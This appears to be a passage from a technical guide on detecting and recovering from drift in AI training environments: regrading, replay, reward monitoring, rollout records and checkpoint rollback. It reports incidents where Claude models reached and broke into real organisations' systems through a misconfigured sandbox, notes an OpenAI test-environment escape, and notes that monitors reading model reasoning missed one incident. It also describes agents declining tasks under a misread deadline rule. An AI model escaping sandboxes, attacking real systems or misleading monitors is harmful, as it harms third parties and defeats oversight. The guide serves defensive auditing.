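A developer can store the finished work from the admission audit's rollouts, grade it again later and compare the rewards. The wrong answers it regrades should be nearly correct, because almost any grader rejects an empty repair. Good candidates are failed attempts from real rollouts, exploits that auditors have tried, and correct repairs with one necessary part removed.

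The developer needs to store more wrong attempts if the faulty grader accepts only a small share of them. In overfull-hbox, the pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair, which suggests that the broken grader had accepted about 26% of wrong attempts (16.6 ÷ 63.3). Ten stored wrong attempts would then have had a 95% chance of including at least one that it accepted. If a grader accepted only 5% of wrong attempts, the developer would need 59 for the same chance. These figures assume that the stored attempts resemble the ones the model makes in training, so the developer should add recent attempts as the model improves.

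Regrading tests only the grader. To check what the model would observe, the developer can send the recorded commands to a new container and compare the outputs with the recorded ones. A program can first remove harmless differences, such as process numbers and times in log messages. The earliest remaining difference is the most useful, because the model might have chosen different commands after seeing it. If an output still differs, the developer should replay the commands several more times to rule out a random fault.

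A replay also needs the right date. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) gave coding agents old tasks in copies of a repository from weeks earlier. The agents still read the computer's current date, 19 October 2026, so the deadlines in the old files seemed close. Under one rule in the repository, agents were to put off non-essential work near a deadline, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined the task in 7 of 30 runs. It makes sense to replay an environment twice, once with the clock set to the audit date and once with today's date. If only the second replay differs from the audit, the cause is probably a date trigger.

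A dishonest supplier who knew the stored answers could keep the rewards for those answers the same and change the rewards for everything else. If the supplier hosts the grader, it receives every answer the developer replays and could recognise repeats. The developer can make repeats harder to recognise by renaming variables in the answers or replaying a different selection from a large private collection each time.

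### Asking a model to audit again

A language model can look for faults that no stored answer would reveal, but the evidence on how well it finds drift is mixed. In the Terminal-Bench study, three cheaper models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash) agreed poorly on drift, with a kappa of 0.21 to 0.41. They agreed better on whether a task had any fault (0.55 to 0.77) and on mismatches between instructions and tests (0.60). These models are old, so current cheap models may do better. Agreement also doesn't measure accuracy, since two models can make the same mistake.

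Hassanzadeh Aliabadi measured accuracy directly, but on documentation instead of training environments. The study followed one person's repository of documents and scripts, which AI agents edited daily for six weeks. In this study, drift meant statements that had become false because something else in the repository had changed. Three Claude models each audited a saved copy three times. The copy contained 47 known stale statements and 20 errors planted for the test.

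| Auditing model | Share of real drift found in one audit | Share of planted errors found in one audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26.2% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.1% | 83.3% |

These are averages over three audits. Opus handed its file reading to copies of Haiku, which may explain why it found less real drift than Sonnet. An earlier model audit had already found 22 of the 47 real statements, so the test was probably easier than a new audit would be. At least 93% of the findings in every audit were correct.

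Tests with planted errors therefore overestimate how well an auditor detects real ones. A developer who estimated s, the chance of recognising an altered rollout, from planted errors alone would get too high a value and inspect too few rollouts.

Repeating the audit helped less than it would have if the mistakes had been independent. Three independent audits that each find 49.6% of the drift would together find 87%, but the three Sonnet audits together found 64%. All nine audits missed the same 12 statements.

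Detection also depended on the kind of error. Together, the nine audits found 30 of the 37 statements that contradicted another current file, but only 2 of the 5 that contradicted only the repository's history. This suggests giving the auditor both the approved and current versions of an environment, so that a change appears as a difference between two files. Among the planted errors, the models found every mismatched schedule but only a third of the wrong descriptions of what a script does. A grader that has become more lenient unnoticed is probably more like the wrong descriptions than the mismatched schedules.

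The reasoning in a rollout can also mislead the model auditing it. After Claude models attacked real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic tried new monitors on the transcripts. The monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A developer could reduce this risk by showing one auditor only the commands, the outputs and the environment's files.

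### Watching for a shift in rewards

The training software already records every reward, so monitoring them takes almost no extra work. The difficulty is that daily pass rates are noisy. If the invoice task supplies 100 rollouts a day and the true pass rate is 50%, the observed daily rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points from chance alone.

A cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, detects small shifts by adding them up over several days:

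Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

Here xₜ is the pass rate on day t, μ is the expected pass rate, and k is a small allowance that stops ordinary noise from accumulating. The sum never falls below zero, and the test raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit h. A second sum, with the sign of xₜ − μ reversed, detects falls in the pass rate.

In the example below, μ is 50 points, k is 2.5 and h is 20. The grader becomes more lenient after day 4, and the true pass rate rises to 60%.

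| Day | Pass rate | Pass rate − μ − k | Sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 47% | −5.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 55% | +2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 49% | −3.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 59% | +6.5 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 62% | +9.5 | 16 |
| 7 | 57% | +4.5 | 20.5 (alarm) |

No single day exceeded 65%, which is three standard deviations above the average, so an alarm set at that threshold would not have gone off.

With these settings and normally distributed noise, the two sums together raise a false alarm about once every 168 days in each environment, or almost once a day across a set of 147. Raising h to 25 reduces false alarms across the set to about one every three days, and the test then takes about four days on average to detect a 10-point shift. A selective fault that affects 5% of rollouts moves the pass rate by at most 5 points, and even the original, more sensitive setting needs about eight days to detect that.

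The bigger problem is that an increase from 50% to 60% might only mean that the model has learned to handle holidays. To distinguish learning from a change in the environment, the developer can keep one saved version of the model and regularly run it in the environment. Its pass rate should change only by chance or because the environment has changed. But 100 such rollouts a day would double the cost of the invoice task, and with ten a day the standard deviation of the daily pass rate would be 16 points. Applying the test to the rewards of stored answers is cheaper, much as Li did with judge scores.

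Infrastructure failures can also change the pass rate. In one analysis, Buchanan and colleagues excluded roughly 27% of trials because of problems such as crashed containers and interrupted model services. A developer who scores these failures as zero could mistake an outage at a cloud provider for a change in the grader, so it is better to track them separately.

### Certifying a change that someone intended

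Some changes are deliberate and harmless, such as a repair or an event that is part of the task. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to certify environments that change while an agent is working. In one of its tasks, an agent books a clinic appointment. After the agent has loaded a page with the clinic's location, the software moves the session elsewhere, and the booking has to suit the new location. If the agent books the wrong session, the cause may be the agent's mistake, a change that came too early, or an error in the grader.

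EnvOS therefore runs five checks before it admits a task:

- The right record changes at the right moment, only once, and nothing else changes.
- The pages the agent can load match the stored record.
- A scripted solution can still complete the task after the change.
- A deliberately careless script fails.
- The grader accepts valid results and rejects known corruptions and near misses.

Each check ends in a pass, a violation or an error in the check itself, and an error doesn't count as a pass. The last two checks use known-bad behaviour, like the stored wrong answers for the invoice task.

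During a run, EnvOS saves the application's events, the agent's actions, the application's final state and what the agent received. It records the server sending a page and the agent receiving it as separate events. The grader first decides whether the episode was valid and scores it only if it was. In training, this order would cause many rollouts to be discarded instead of wrongly scored zero. Separately written code then reconstructs the verdict from the saved evidence, leaving a point unresolved if the evidence is insufficient.

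Kadu and colleagues tested this process on corrupted episodes. It accepted none of the 26 that people had designed from the rules alone. It caught 25 of 39 from an outside source, while simple log checks caught 4. It probably did worse on the outside set because people working from the rules tend to invent corruptions that the rules cover.

The results also show that a small change to one page can matter a lot. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in 0 of 16 tasks when the confirmation page had no extra information, 2 of 16 when the page had a reminder to check the location, and 15 of 16 when it displayed the current location. A supplier who redesigned that page could therefore raise the pass rate from 0% to 94% without changing the grader.

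### What to record for each rollout

Once a check finds a change, the developer has to work out which rollouts the change affected. That is possible only if the training system saved enough information about each rollout when it ran.

| Record | What the developer can find out later |
|---|---|
| The rollout's identifier, its group, the model version that produced it and the update that used it | Which updates an altered rollout reached |
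| Digests of the image, task files, lockfile and grader | Which rollouts used a faulty version |
| The network rules in force, and each outside response with its address and time | What a website or service returned that day |
| The judge's exact version, its prompt and its full answer | Whether a new judge explains a changed score |
| Start, finish and grading times, and the container's own clock | Whether the rollout fell within the period of the change |
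| The machine type, kernel version and whether the container was new | Whether hardware or leftover files played a part |
| The model's actions, the observations and the finished work | What reward the repaired grader would give |

Storing outside responses can take little space, because many rollouts receive the same response and it only needs to be saved once. If 100,000 rollouts each download a 50-kilobyte holiday table, saving every copy takes 5 gigabytes, but saving the table once and adding a 32-byte digest to each record takes about 3 megabytes.

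The developer also has to be able to trust the records. A hash chain makes later edits visible by including the digest of each entry in the next one:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ‖ entryₜ)

H computes the digest, and ‖ joins the two pieces. If someone edits entry 500, its digest no longer matches, and neither does any digest after it. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute the chain, so the developer should regularly save the latest digest where that person can't change it.

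Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, tested such a log on small neural networks that learned two simple control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. The log contained every step in the environment and a digest of the model's weights before and after each update. A separate program then repeated the recorded actions from the same starting conditions and checked whether the states and rewards matched the log exactly.

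An intact chain shows that nobody edited the log afterwards, but Liu acknowledges that the program that wrote it may have recorded something false. The replay works only with the recorded version of the environment, and Liu didn't test it on different hardware. The replay also doesn't recover the state of the optimizer, the part of the training software that calculates each update. Language-model environments are harder to replay exactly than these control tasks, because their outputs often contain times and other incidental details.

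Another fault in an early version of Liu's log was that its digest covered a counter that had no effect on training, so two identical runs got different digests. This mistake is easy to repeat in a rollout record. A single digest of the whole record would include the time, so it would be different for every rollout. The record should instead have separate digests for the image, the grader and each response.

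If package versions aren't recorded during training, it may never be possible to establish which ones a run used. In *BAPR*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) compared ways of controlling a simulated running robot. For each training run, they had saved the path to the Python program but not the versions of the packages it used, which can change while the path stays the same. When they inspected the computers in September 2026, one group had version 0.10.5 of the simulator and another had 0.12.1, but this didn't establish which version either group had during training. Nine of the ten runs of their own method had used the first group, compared with four of ten for a standard method, so differences between simulator versions might explain part of the result.

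Such differences can be large enough to matter. In a single test, correcting one calculation in the simulator raised the same controller's score in the same episode from 4,214 to 4,512. The researchers later trained new controllers with matching versions, and their method still performed better. That supports their conclusion about the method, but they don't know which simulator the original runs used.

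### Searching 141,006 runs for a misconfiguration

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a large-scale search for affected evaluation runs, which is the same task as searching for affected training runs. Irregular, a company that tests the security capabilities of AI models, had supplied environments in which Claude had to break into a fictional target. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

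Anthropic began its review on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

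Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1.2% would have missed all six about 93% of the time, so sampling is a poor way to find a fault this rare. Anthropic could find all six runs because it had kept the transcripts.

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew the connection was open. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular's post-mortem describes the access as unintentional. In its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular calls for a discussion of standards for internet access in tests before a model's release.

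The review was fast, but Anthropic later explained that it had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning. An initial scan selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

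A record of each run's network rules could have replaced much of this search with a lookup. But it would have to show the rules actually in force, since both companies believed that the connection was closed. For example, each container could try to contact an outside address when it starts and save the result.

When a supplier hosts an environment, the buyer depends on the supplier's records. A commentary in SC Media recommends that evaluation companies keep a dated record of every run, including the environment's version, the network rules and the model's configuration. It also recommends two contract terms that would suit training environments. One would require the supplier to notify every customer whose runs used a faulty configuration, even if another customer's test revealed the fault. The other would let customers ask which of their past runs used that configuration.

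### Discarding rollouts and returning to a checkpoint

Suppose the holiday test disappeared from the invoice task on 1 April and the developer finds out eight days later. If the grader's digest changed, the developer can immediately find the first affected rollout in the records. If a website changed instead, the developer can run the stored answers against the saved responses to find when the rewards changed. With one saved response per hour, there are 192 candidates, and halving the range with each test finds the change in at most eight tests.

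How to treat an altered rollout depends on what the change affected. If only the grader changed, the developer can rescore the saved work with the repaired grader and keep the rollout. If the model saw wrong observations, the developer has to discard the rollout, because the model might have acted differently with correct ones.

One false reward also affects the rest of its group. Suppose two of eight repairs are correct and the grader wrongly accepts a third. The mean reward rises from 0.25 to 0.375. The simplest form of group-relative training subtracts this mean from each reward, so each correct repair gets +0.625 instead of +0.75, and each rejected one gets −0.375 instead of −0.25. The developer therefore has to recalculate or discard the whole group.

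This is enough if the training software hasn't used the group yet. If it has, the model's weights already reflect the false rewards, and the developer may want to return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from earlier in training. Suppose the software first used an altered group in update 4,120, it saves a checkpoint every 100 updates, and training has reached update 4,900. The latest clean checkpoint is from update 4,100, and returning to it means repeating 800 updates. The developer couldn't identify this checkpoint from the time of the change alone, because there can be a delay between grading a rollout and training on it.

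The developer has to restore the optimizer's state as well as the weights, because the optimizer usually keeps running averages of past updates, which would still contain the effect of the altered groups. If any software chooses tasks by their pass rates, the developer also has to restore the earlier rates. Rollouts from other environments after update 4,100 may be sound, but most would have to be generated again because they came from versions of the model that the developer has abandoned.

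No developer appears to have publicly described returning a language model to an earlier checkpoint because an environment had changed, so it is hard to say when doing so is worthwhile. The invoice task would have supplied 800 rollouts in those eight days. If each update used 256 rollouts, that is 0.4% of the total, and many of the 800 would have received the correct reward anyway. But even a small share can do harm, and further training removed only part of a planted behaviour in the Atari experiment described earlier.

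Before deciding, the developer can test for damage by giving checkpoint 4,100 and the current model new invoice problems that involve holidays, and scoring their answers with the repaired grader. If the current model ignores holidays more often, it has probably learned from the false credit. If it does at least as well, the developer might reasonably continue from update 4,900 with the repaired environment, although this test would not detect side effects on other kinds of tasks.

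All of this depends on checkpoint 4,100 still existing. A developer who saves space by keeping only the five most recent checkpoints would have deleted it several days before anyone noticed the fault. It is safer to keep at least one checkpoint from before the last date when every environment passed its checks.
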